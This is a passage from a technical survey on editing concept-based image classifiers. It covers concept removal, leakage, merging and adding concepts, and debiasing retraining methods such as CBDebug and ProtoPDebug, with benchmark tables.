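A neural network's $H$ can be impossible to invert, so Hu and colleagues replace it with an approximation that is more stable and faster to compute. They tested the method by removing randomly chosen concepts, one from the knee X-ray model and ten from the bird model. The F1 scores here are for the final labels.

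| Pictures | F1 after retraining | F1 after the edit | Minutes to retrain | Minutes to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| Birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.378 | 0.376 | 355.85 | 2.48 |

Editing the model to remove a concept was 110 to 148 times faster than retraining it, and the edited model's scores were within the variation between retraining runs. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) added a skin lesion dataset, on which the edit took 0.30 minutes and retraining took 36.11. The F1 score was 0.761 after the edit and 0.770 after retraining, the largest gap among the four datasets. Both papers also report a fall from 297.77 to 2.36 minutes, but for correcting concept labels.

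Errors could build up over successive edits, since each edit starts from an approximate model. Lin and colleagues tested this by corrupting 10% of the concept attributes in the bird data and removing the corruption in ten rounds. The edited model did worse than a retrained one throughout, but the gap stayed about the same.

The calculation can also show in advance which removals will substantially reduce the model's performance. When Hu and colleagues removed the ten bird concepts that the calculation ranked as most influential, the F1 score fell by more than 0.025. Removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. But a concept's influence does not show whether it is legitimate, since a spurious concept can be highly influential.

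These tests show that the edit closely matches the accuracy of retraining, but not that retraining would remove a spurious concept's effect. A model retrained without "water background" may learn to get the same information from other concepts, and an edit that accurately approximates that model would have the same fault.

### Removing grey from a confounded classifier

The Binder's developers tested whether removing a known spurious concept improves a classifier. They used a version of the CLEVR-Hans3 dataset in which each picture's class depends on one object. In one of the three classes, every large cube was grey in the training and validation pictures but could be any colour in the test pictures. The classifier was a neural network that received the Binder's symbols as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each concept present.

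The model was 99.22% accurate on the confounded validation pictures but only 79.29% on the unconfounded test pictures. If the three classes were equally common and accuracy on the other two stayed the same, accuracy on the large cubes would have been about 39%.

The developers compared two remedies. In the first, they left the symbols unchanged and retrained the classifier with a penalty. Simulated human feedback marked the concepts that the classifier shouldn't use, and the loss grew whenever an explanation method showed that these concepts had contributed to an answer. In the second, they set every "grey" value to zero and retrained the classifier on the changed symbols.

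Both remedies reduced the effect of the spurious concept, and zeroing worked better. These results come from a single model, and the paper charts them without giving exact figures. Zeroing is also simpler, because the training doesn't have to balance correct answers against acceptable explanations.

To remove grey fully, a person has to zero it in all four blocks where the developers found it. In the block where grey shares a concept with red, zeroing the shared concept also removes some information about red, but keeping it leaves some information about grey.

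Zeroing can also leave a clue behind. Each block normally has exactly one active concept, so if grey is the only value set to zero in a colour block, a block with no active concept means the object is grey. A retrained classifier could learn this. The improved test accuracy suggests that it didn't rely on the clue much, but the method doesn't prevent it from doing so. Deleting grey's exemplars from the table hides the colour better, because grey objects then share a symbol with objects of some other colour, but it also makes the grey objects' descriptions wrong.

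### How a removed concept survives

Leakage is information about one concept that other concepts carry, often in their exact values. Suppose a model gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.93 for seabirds photographed over water and 0.88 for seabirds on land. Both values mean that webbed feet are present, but the difference reveals the background. After someone removes "water background", a prediction layer can still recover it from the value of "webbed feet".

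Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions based on mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's value for it and $Y$ the class label. Leakage between concepts, and leakage about the label, occur when

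$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

These formal definitions of leakage count only information beyond the true concept values. If seabirds usually appear over water, even a perfect label for "webbed feet" contains some information about the background. This isn't leakage under the definitions, but like leakage, it lets a removed concept keep some influence.

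Rounding the values to 0 or 1 weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes. For example, a model may mark webbed feet as present more often when the image contains water.

One way to measure leakage is to shuffle the concept labels between training pictures, so that they carry no information about the picture or its class, and retrain the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. In this test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a model built without human concept labels, because its prediction layer took class information from the continuous concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead starts with the concepts least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's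 values. If the model's values predict the label better, they carry information that they shouldn't.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that removing a concept will work. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one scored almost zero only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Removing a concept from such a model may not affect its answers.

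Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a variant with an extra connection from the encoder to the answer, which creates a similar bypass. The same pruning and rescaling gained 5.8 points in this variant, compared with 9.3 in their standard model. They attribute the smaller gain to information about the spurious concept left in the extra connection.

Most research treats leakage as a fault, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is useful when the vocabulary is incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" may need other concepts to carry that information. Blocking all leakage would then lower accuracy and make human corrections to concept values less useful. This argument is reasonable for a model that nobody plans to edit, but it conflicts with removal, because a prediction layer that can recover the missing "scales" can recover a deleted "water background"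 in the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that spurious shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a general problem of neural networks.

### Why single units are rarely purely spurious

One might hope to avoid these problems by deleting the encoder's own units, the individual numbers in an encoding, that respond to the spurious concept. This works only if each unit holds one kind of information. Suppose $s$ is 1 for a seabird and 0 for any other bird, $w$ is 1 for a water background and 0 for land, and an encoding contains two units:

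$$u_1 = s + w, \qquad u_2 = s - w$$

Both units respond to the bird and to the water in the background, so deleting either one leaves a unit that still depends on the water. Their sum, $u_1 + u_2 = 2s$, depends only on the bird, so the useful information can be separated from the spurious information by combining the units, but not by deleting one of them.

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues looked for this kind of mixing in real encoders in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land. They computed how strongly each pixel influenced each unit, then scored the unit by subtracting the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. They kept the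 units with the highest scores and trained a new linear prediction layer on them.

The table shows results for ResNet-50, an encoder with 2,048 units. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

| Input to the prediction layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| The 100 units most focused on the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
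| A learned combination of units | 91.2% | 78.7% |

Deleting units improved ResNet-50's results, which suggests that some of its units respond more to the background than to the bird. With DINOv2, keeping only the units most focused on the bird made the results worse. Its units' scores also varied less than ResNet-50's, and Darbinyan and colleagues concluded that individual units were probably neither purely spurious nor purely useful.

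The learned combination in the last row works like the sum $u_1 + u_2$. A linear autoencoder divides the encoding into one part that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one for everything else, and the prediction layer uses only the bird part. Training uses a rebalanced set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This method gave better results than deleting units for both ResNet-50 and DINOv2, but it requires a background label for every training picture.

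## Merging and adding concepts

A reviewer who finds two concepts for purple usually wants to keep the colour and remove the duplicate. A merge does this by giving both concepts the same symbol. *Neural Concept Binder* merges concept $m$ into concept $b$ by changing every symbol $v_l = m$ to $b$ in one block's list of pairs $(\mathrm{enc}_l, v_l)$. Both sets of exemplars stay in the list, and all distances stay the same.

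### What a merge changes

The table shows the toy colour block after a correct merge, and then after a second, wrong one.

| Stored exemplar | Original symbol | After merging the two purples | After also merging red with purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | grey | grey | grey |
| (4, 0) | red | red | purple-1 |
| (0, 4) | purple-1 | purple-1 | purple-1 |
| (1, 4) | purple-2 | purple-1 | purple-1 |

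After the first merge, the purple objects at (0.8, 3.9) and (0.4, 3.9) both get the symbol purple-1. Deleting purple-2 would do the same for these two objects, but not for every purple object. Suppose a dimly lit purple object is at (2.5, 2.4). Its closest exemplar is purple-2's at (1, 4), a distance of 2.19, so after the merge it gets the symbol purple-1. If purple-2 is deleted instead, the closest exemplar is red's at 2.83, compared with 2.97 for purple-1's, so the object gets the symbol red. A merge can't cause this error, because an object's new symbol depends only on its old one.

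The second merge is harmful. It gives the symbol purple-1 to both a red object at (3.9, 0.2) and the purple one at (0.8, 3.9), which are 4.83 apart. The encodings still differ, and so do the exemplars in the table, but a decision tree that receives only the symbols can't separate red from purple unless another block also records colour.

Merging in this way works only within a block. The Binder's developers found grey in four blocks, and relabelling could not have merged the four greys into one, because each block has its own list and always contributes its own symbol.

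Models that use continuous values need a different operation. If two sparse-autoencoder features have values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a linear prediction layer gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, someone can replace both with their sum:

$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 \;\rightarrow\; w\,(z_1 + z_2)$$

Merging two concepts doesn't change any of the model's answers if their weights were already equal for every class. If the weights were very different, the prediction layer was using the distinction between the concepts, which is a reason to look again before merging them.

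### Deciding whether two concepts are the same

The test that takes the least computation is the distance between encodings. It works in the toy block, where the purples are by far the closest pair, but it can fail when training pushes similar things apart. *ProtoPShare* (2020) describes this in prototype networks where each class starts with its own prototypes. Training separates the prototypes of different classes, so two that show nearly the same thing can end up far apart. The method therefore uses the training data to measure similarity. For the most similar pairs, it removes one prototype together with its weights.

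Merging concepts because they are close together can also be a mistake. If an encoder barely separates dark blue from purple, their exemplars will be close together, and merging them would lose the little separation that exists.

Another test compares the concepts' names. De Santis and colleagues put each name into a sentence that mentions the domain, such as bird species, and turn the sentence into a vector with an OpenAI text-embedding model. They merge concepts whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, use CLIP's text vectors and a threshold of 0.9. They go through the list in order and delete any concept too similar to an earlier one.

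The two thresholds are not comparable because they apply to different embedding models, and the shared sentence probably raises all the similarities in the first method. A team that reuses a threshold should therefore look at the pairs just above and below it in its own vocabulary.

The order of the list can matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lake" has a similarity of 0.92 to both "pond" and "reservoir", which have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. If "lake" comes first, it eliminates both of the others. If "pond" comes first, it eliminates only "lake", and "reservoir" stays on the list.

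Concepts with similar names can also have different values. In Wang and Paschke's model, a concept's value is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the concept's text vector. Two text vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$ apart, so in principle their values for the same picture can differ by that much.

The risk is greater for learned features, because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. Suppose a model names two features "water", but one responds to open sea and the other to wet roads. Merging them would combine open sea, a spurious concept for seabirds, with something unrelated. De Santis and colleagues limit the harm by training a new concept layer on pictures labelled for the shared name. To choose those pictures, they put the merged features' activations on a common scale and treat them as one unit.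 This still loses the distinction between open sea and wet roads. Matching by name can just as easily miss duplicates. If one feature is called "fuel nozzle" and its duplicate "chainsaw handle", no threshold on names will bring them together.

A language model can also judge whether two concepts look the same. The rule about indistinguishable photographs in *VIGOR* merges "couch" with "sofa" and "bathroom" with "restroom", but keeps "creek" apart from "river". It is one of seven rules in the cleaning prompt:

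1. Keep one spelling of each word.
2. Keep the singular, except for words like "scissors".
3. Keep one form of each root, such as "gray" for "grayish".
4. Merge words whose photographs would be indistinguishable.
5. Remove a concept that others in the list can express. "Runner" goes because the list has "person" and "running", but "firefighter" stays because of the distinctive equipment.
6. Fix or remove concepts in the wrong category.
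7. Remove collective words for people, such as "crowd".

VIGOR began with 21,352 candidate words. Three language models voted on each word, which needed two votes to stay. GPT-5.4 then applied the seven rules to all the remaining words at once, because finding duplicates requires seeing the whole list. The final vocabulary has 3,011 concepts. The cleaning step did not use a vote, and human evaluators rated annotated image regions, so their ratings do not show how often the merges were right.

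These rules are for a general vocabulary of words, and a reviewer of learned concepts should not adopt them all. The second rule merges "egg" with "eggs", although a photograph of one egg looks very different from a photograph of a full carton. The fourth can also be too strict. If purple-1 holds brightly lit objects and purple-2 dim ones, people could easily tell their photographs apart, yet a colour vocabulary needs only one purple. The reviewer should compare pictures and ask whether any difference between them matters for the task.

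### When one concept is spread over several features

All of these tests look for duplicates by comparing two concepts at a time, so they can miss a concept that training has divided into pieces. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that this often happens when sparse autoencoders process images. Several features share one concept, neighbouring patches of the same region activate different features, and a feature is inactive in places inside the object it should cover. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the match between human concepts and features as many-to-many, so a reviewer can't assume that each concept has one feature.

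In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied how InceptionV1, an older image classifier, represents curves at different angles. A sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each narrow range of angles. When they instead trained a network whose units are small groups of directions, a single group covered every angle. On artificial data with known factors, the groups recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in a factor, while the best single match from the ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%.

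Pieces like these fail every test for a merge. Their directions and photographs differ, and their names may too ("curve opening left", "curve opening upwards"). They may also rarely be active together, because a curve has only one angle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore look for pairs of features that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. They record whether each feature is on or off for many inputs, fit a statistical model that gives every pair a positive or negative coupling, and group the strongly coupled features. On artificial data, the groups matched the true concepts. Their other evidence comes mainly from language models, and they warn that the method becomes unreliable when features respond to several things.

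Merging such a group would usually be a mistake because it would erase the angle. It is better to keep the values separate and record that the features belong together, so a reviewer who later decides to remove "curve" can remove all of them.

### Adding a concept from a few examples

A person can add a concept to the Binder without training the encoder further. They collect objects that show the new concept, encode them and store the encodings from the relevant block under an unused symbol. They can also add an encoding to an existing concept if its stored exemplars cover it poorly.

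In the toy block, the green object at (2, 2) became purple-2 because the vocabulary had no green. Storing (2, 2) with the new symbol "green" corrects this, but the dim purple object at (2.5, 2.4) also becomes green because it is only 0.64 from the new exemplar. Storing that object as another exemplar of purple would fix its description. Before accepting a new concept, a reviewer should therefore check that the intended objects change symbol and list any others that do.

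One example is rarely enough to place the borders well. The Binder paper compares tables that hold only each cluster's average with tables that also hold individual examples. In a decision-tree test on CLEVR-Easy, adding individual examples raised accuracy from 90.5% to 94.2% with 20 training objects, and from 98.8% to 99.0% with 2,000. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the tables with extra examples did better in all eight comparisons across the two sets of pictures. The examples should also vary in everything except the new concept. If all the green examples are in shadow, the new entry may match dark objects of any colour.

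This method can only add concepts that the encoder already captures. CB-SAE also trains new features for concepts that a user specifies. With either method, a prediction layer trained earlier has no weight for the new concept, so adding it changes the layer's input but does not immediately improve its answers.

### Turning position into "left" and "right"

The Binder's developers tested additions on position, which the clustering had cut into arbitrary pieces. The new task needed only two concepts, "left half" and "right half". A simulated person who knew which block held position revised it in two ways:

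- **Merging.** The person went through every concept in the block and merged it into either "left" or "right".
- **Replacing.** The person discarded the stored entries and put in encodings from chosen pictures of objects on the left and on the right.

The developers then trained a classifier to predict "left" or "right" from the revised symbols. Both revisions made the information easy to recover. The result comes from a single trained Binder, and the paper gives the accuracies only in a chart. Replacing takes less inspection, because nobody has to look at every old cluster.

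Merging and replacement make different errors. Merging can't split a cluster that crosses the middle of the picture. If nine equal clusters ran from left to right, the fifth would lie half on each side, so either symbol would be wrong for half its objects, about 6% of the total. Replacement puts the border halfway between the nearest left and right examples. If encodings changed evenly with position, a left example at 20% of the picture's width and a right example at 60% would put the border at 40%. Objects between 40% and 50%, a tenth of the total, would then get the wrong symbol. Placing the examples at equal distances from the middle would avoid this.

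Even good borders leave a continuous quantity poorly described. Two objects on either side of a border get different symbols although they almost touch, while two at opposite ends of the same cluster get the same one. The symbols also have no order, so nothing tells a decision tree that cluster 7 lies between clusters 6 and 8. Precision is expensive too. If $k$ equal clusters divide a line of length 1, and each symbol stands for the centre of its cluster, the average error is

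$$\frac{1}{4k}$$

Ten clusters give an average error of 2.5% of the width. Covering height as well takes 100 symbols, and halving both errors takes 400.

A list of symbols represents position well only when the task needs a few coarse categories. The developers call it debatable whether a discrete vocabulary should represent position at all. For finer distinctions, the Binder can pass the original encoding to the next step. Another option is to use groups of directions, as Fel and colleagues do. Each group gives one value for how strongly a concept is present and further values for how it varies. In DINOv3, the average group used two to four dimensions, which suggests that many visual concepts vary continuously.

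### When to merge, and how to undo it

Merging is safer than removal when a concept is clearly real and the only doubt is whether it needs its own symbol. Its objects then keep a description that fits them, and its exemplars remain available. Removal or closer inspection is better for a concept that mixes several colours, because merging it into a good concept such as purple would spoil the good one. Merging also doesn't make spurious concepts harmless. "Sea" and "water background" can still mislead a seabird classifier after a merge, but merging them first means that a later removal catches both.

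Although a merge deletes no exemplars, the Binder's version overwrites their symbols, so the edited table no longer shows which exemplars of purple-1 came from purple-2. To keep the merge reversible, a team can leave the original symbols unchanged and store a separate list of replacements, such as "purple-2 → purple-1". The model looks up the original symbol, then applies the list. Deleting a line from the list undoes that merge, even after many others.

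The list should also include who made each merge and why. VIGOR similarly prompts the model to return, for every merge, the rule it applied, the words it compared, the one it kept and the ones it removed. If the team retrains the prediction layer after a merge, it should also save the old weights, because the retrained layer will not have learned to use purple-2.

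## Retraining after a removal

After removing a concept, a team can retrain the model to work without it. Retraining on the same pictures may teach the model the spurious concept again, because it learned the concept from them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduced CBDebug, which uses the reviewer's verdicts to change the training data before retraining. CBDebug did better than removal alone or ordinary retraining in all of the paper's comparisons that used human reviewers, though the size of the gain varied a lot.

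### Two ways a removal can fail

Enouen and Galhotra say that removal alone may not be enough, because of leakage and because the model may have little else to rely on.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a model labels a bird "waterbird" when 3 × lake + 1 × hooked beak is greater than 2, and "landbird" otherwise. A hook-beaked waterbird scores 4 on a lake and 1 on land, so the model is right only on the lake. Without "lake", the bird scores 1 everywhere, and the model labels every bird "landbird". Another model might have ten bird concepts with a weight of 0.25 each. A waterbird that shows all ten scores 2.5 without "lake", so removing "lake" from this model is safe.

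*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Proto-RSet, which edits prototype networks without changing the encoder or the prototypes, and applied it to a skin-lesion classifier. Proto-RSet approximates the set of all prediction-layer weights that keep the training loss within a limit, usually 10% above the minimum. To remove a prototype, it looks for weights in this set that are zero for that prototype. If there are none, it warns the user.

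Donnelly and colleagues wanted to remove ten of a classifier's 21 prototypes because they showed background or duplicated others. Removing nine raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. They then removed the tenth despite a warning from Proto-RSet, and accuracy fell to 57.9%. Next, they added 25 randomly chosen patches as new prototypes and discarded the nine of these that mostly showed background. The remaining 16 gave the model the alternatives it had lacked, so they could remove all ten original targets and keep accuracy at 70.4%.

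### From verdicts to training weights

For CBDebug, the reviewer only has to decide whether to keep or remove each concept. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the original model to compute the value of every removed concept in every training picture. These values replace background labels that someone would otherwise have to make by hand.
2. Give each picture a weight, chosen so that the removed concepts' values no longer predict the class.
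3. Mix images of the removed concepts into some of the pictures.
4. Retrain the model on the new pictures with the new weights.

The second step uses permutation weighting, which Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019) developed in *Permutation Weighting* to estimate causal effects. If older patients take a medicine more often, for example, the method weights the patients so that age and treatment become unrelated, as they would be in a randomised trial. In CBDebug, the class label takes the place of the treatment and the removed concepts take the place of age.

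The method makes a copy of the data and shuffles the labels in it, which breaks any link between the labels and the concept values. It then trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled copy from the real data. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a label $y$ with concept values $v$ comes from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \approx \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y, v)}$$

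The numerator on the right is the frequency this combination would have if the label and concepts were unrelated. The denominator is its actual frequency, so rare combinations get large weights.

Here is a small invented case with 100 pictures and one removed concept, "water", which is either present or absent.

| Bird and background | Real pictures | Expected after shuffling | $\eta$ | Weight $u$ | Weighted total |
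|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 40 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 25 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 25 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 40 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.625 | 25 |

Before weighting, a model could identify 80% of the birds from the background alone. After weighting, the background tells it nothing.

A single shuffle rarely gives exactly 25 of each, so Arbour and colleagues average the weights from several shuffles. CBDebug uses five shuffles. It also splits the data into five parts and computes each part's weights with a classifier trained on the other four. Permutation weighting can use many continuous concept values at once, while some other methods need someone to sort the pictures into groups first.

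On real data, the weights correct only part of the imbalance. The next table shows the training pictures in Waterbirds and the average weights that CBDebug computed from one user's verdicts. The third column shows the result of applying the formula to the true backgrounds.

| Bird and background | Training pictures | Weight for exact balance | Average CBDebug weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
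| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

Without weights, 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Exact balance would make both shares 74%. With CBDebug's weights, the shares are about 39% and 88%, so the background still predicts the bird, though much less well. One likely reason is that the small classifier sees only the values of the removed concepts, which don't perfectly indicate the background.

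Reweighting also needs at least a few pictures that break the pattern, so it can't help if every waterbird in the training set is on water. Even with 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, training can become unstable because each of them gets so much weight.

The third step, augmentation, reduces this problem. It mostly changes pictures with low weights, since these tend to follow the spurious pattern. The probability of changing a picture is

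$$p = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ in most of the experiments. A picture with the lowest weight always changes, one with the highest never does, and one halfway between changes with a probability of 25%.

If the concepts are image patches, CBDebug pastes patches of removed concepts into a picture. If they are words, it blends the picture (75%) with a generated image of one removed concept (25%). A waterbird over water might get a faint layer of bamboo but keep the label "waterbird". Bamboo then appears with both kinds of bird, so it becomes a worse clue to which kind is shown.

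These steps make a wrong verdict more harmful than it would be with simple removal. If a reviewer marks "webbed feet" as spurious, CBDebug weakens the link between webbed feet and waterbirds throughout the training data, so the model is less likely to use any concept related to feet. Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate verdicts can undo the method's gains.

### Six people review two kinds of concept

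Six computer science graduate students reviewed two kinds of model: PIP-Net, a prototype network, and the Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with concepts that CLIP computes from text. Enouen and Galhotra used two tasks for each kind, Waterbirds and telling cats from dogs in MetaShift, a set of photographs where an indoor or outdoor setting is the spurious clue. They trained every model three times from different random starting points, and two students reviewed each resulting model.

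For PIP-Net, the students saw the ten patches that most strongly activated a concept and could open three whole pictures. For the text model, they saw only names.

| Average agreement between two reviewers | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 97.9% | 82.4% |
| Text concepts | 51.4% | 44.8% |

If these figures count every concept that got the same verdict from both reviewers, agreement on the text concepts was about what two people would reach by tossing coins. One possible reason is that the list of concepts included textures such as "lacelike" and "bumpy", which could describe either feathers or a background. The high agreement on patches also needs caution, because reviewers who keep most of a long list can often agree by chance. If two reviewers each removed ten of 150 concepts at random, they would agree on about 88% of them.

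The students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, and the instructions for the text model stated that its list deliberately included some. A reviewer of an ordinary model would have less help.

### What retraining added

For PIP-Net, Enouen and Galhotra fine-tuned the whole model, including the encoder, for half as long as the original training. For the text model, they froze the encoder and the concept vectors and retrained only the prediction layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the six sessions.

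| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Text model, Waterbirds | Text model, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, then plain retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
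| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

With PIP-Net, plain retraining undid most of the small gain from removal. CBDebug's gain was larger on Waterbirds, and neither reweighting nor augmentation achieved it alone. Average accuracy there also rose slightly, from 92.3% to 93.7%, so the worst group did not improve at the expense of the others.

With the text model on Waterbirds, removal alone cut worst-group accuracy almost in half. CBDebug doubled the original accuracy, but only to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. The standard deviation across sessions was 16.2 points. Reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, but the difference is small compared with that variation. A team would need to test several training runs before relying on such a model.

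Enouen and Galhotra suspect that removal harmed the text model more because its concept list was short. It used roughly 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and may have left useful bird concepts unused because the background was such a good clue. Removing the background concepts then left it with little evidence, like the model with only "lake" and "hooked beak". This explanation fits the skin-lesion case, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of list length, since the two models also differ in their encoders and kinds of concepts.

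The volunteers in the 2022 study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues also worked with short lists, and removal alone did help them. But the flaw in those models affected one class out of five, whereas in Waterbirds both classes depend on the background.

Human verdicts also seem to add information that automatic methods cannot infer. Learning from Failure, which uses the course of training to estimate which pictures break a spurious pattern, reached 75.4% with PIP-Net on Waterbirds. CBDebug, which uses human verdicts, reached 79.4%, although its results varied by 4.3 points.

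### GPT-3.5 as the reviewer

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, which classified the text concepts by name. In the prompt, they defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label only because of bias in the data. GPT-3.5 returned a verdict and a short reason for each concept. It classified each name once, so its verdicts didn't depend on consistent descriptions of many exemplars, whereas GPT-4's edits to the Binder had.

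On average, GPT-3.5 marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. The table compares the results for the text model on Waterbirds, again as worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Students' verdicts | GPT-3.5's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Removal, then plain retraining | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 |

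After GPT-3.5's removals, the unretrained model was wrong about nearly every picture in its worst group. Retraining improved its accuracy because the prediction layer could give weight to other concepts. The higher scores after retraining show that a model can recover from heavy removal if a suitable retraining step follows and enough useful concepts are available. They don't prove that GPT-3.5 was the better reviewer, because the students' results varied so much.

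The results on two other datasets were less clear. On CelebA, where the model had to tell blond from dark hair and gender was the spurious clue, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On the skin lesion test pictures, where a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the original model scored 39.3 and the retrained one scored 58.0, only a little better than chance.

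### How removed concepts come back

The text model's most important concepts show why plain retraining did so little. Before the review, its top five for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After removal and plain retraining, these were gone, but "bamboo" had appeared. For waterbirds, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake". In MetaShift, the original model associated cats with "bookcase" and the retrained one with "bedroom", which is just as strong a sign of an indoor photograph.

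The model used at most a few dozen of its several hundred available concept names, and the students reviewed only the ones in use. The training pictures still linked birds to backgrounds, so the retrained prediction layer could start using a previously unused name for the same background. A team can make this less likely by searching the full list for names related to each removed concept, such as "water", "river" and "sea" for "lake".

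A search by name won't find every concept affected by the background. "Green primary color" also entered the top five for landbirds after plain retraining. The name describes a bird, but CLIP might give it a higher value when the background is full of leaves.

After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both kinds of bird were all bird features, such as "hawk-like body" and "hooked seabird beak". In the other datasets, the top five also included unrelated concepts, such as "bird" for cats and "granite", "mirror" and "house" for dark hair. The concepts are therefore worth reviewing again after retraining, even with CBDebug.

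Removed concepts can also return. In experiments on prototype networks, Donnelly and colleagues set the weights of removed prototypes to zero, then retrained the prediction layer with a penalty on those weights. The penalty did not keep the weights at zero, and the more prototypes they removed, the more weight the removed ones regained. Fixing the weights at zero prevents this.

### The earlier approach of forbidding a concept

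ProtoPDebug, from Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, leaves the training data as it is and penalises the model for learning a forbidden concept. It works only with prototype networks. The user looks at the training pictures that activate each prototype most and marks any that show something irrelevant. ProtoPDebug cuts out the part of the picture responsible and adds it to a set of forbidden patches. It then trains the model with an extra loss,

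$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in P_y,\ f \in F_y} \mathrm{act}(p, f)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ contains its forbidden patches, and $\mathrm{act}$ measures how similar a prototype is to a patch. The maximum picks out the worst offender in each class. Users can also mark good patches, and a similar loss then rewards the model for keeping them. The process repeats until the user finds nothing more to forbid.

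Bontempelli and colleagues froze the encoder and updated the prototypes. In a test with five kinds of bird, forbidding tree branches as a concept for one bird led the model to learn a chain instead, which also tended to appear with that bird. Correction can therefore take more than one round, because a new spurious concept may appear only after the user has forbidden the old one. After two rounds, no irrelevant prototypes remained, and the average F1 score had risen from 0.56 to 0.62. In a model that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, forbidding regions such as the arms and the area outside the body helped raise the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54.

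Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. When Enouen and Galhotra applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.6%. Each student did only one review, so further rounds might have helped, but CBDebug gained 7.5 points from the same verdicts. ProtoPDebug probably did worse because it penalises similarity to particular patches, and the model can still use any other part of the background to fit the training data.

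Donnelly and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on a larger model, which had learned to recognise birds by coloured squares added to the training pictures. They recruited people online to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares, and used the verdicts of 31 of them. Retraining with ProtoPDebug took 94 minutes on average, compared with about two minutes of computation for Proto-RSet. When they applied one careful user's verdicts, 21 prototypes (6.3% of those in use) still focused on the squares after ProtoPDebug, compared with seven after Proto-RSet. The user had missed all seven and could still have removed them.

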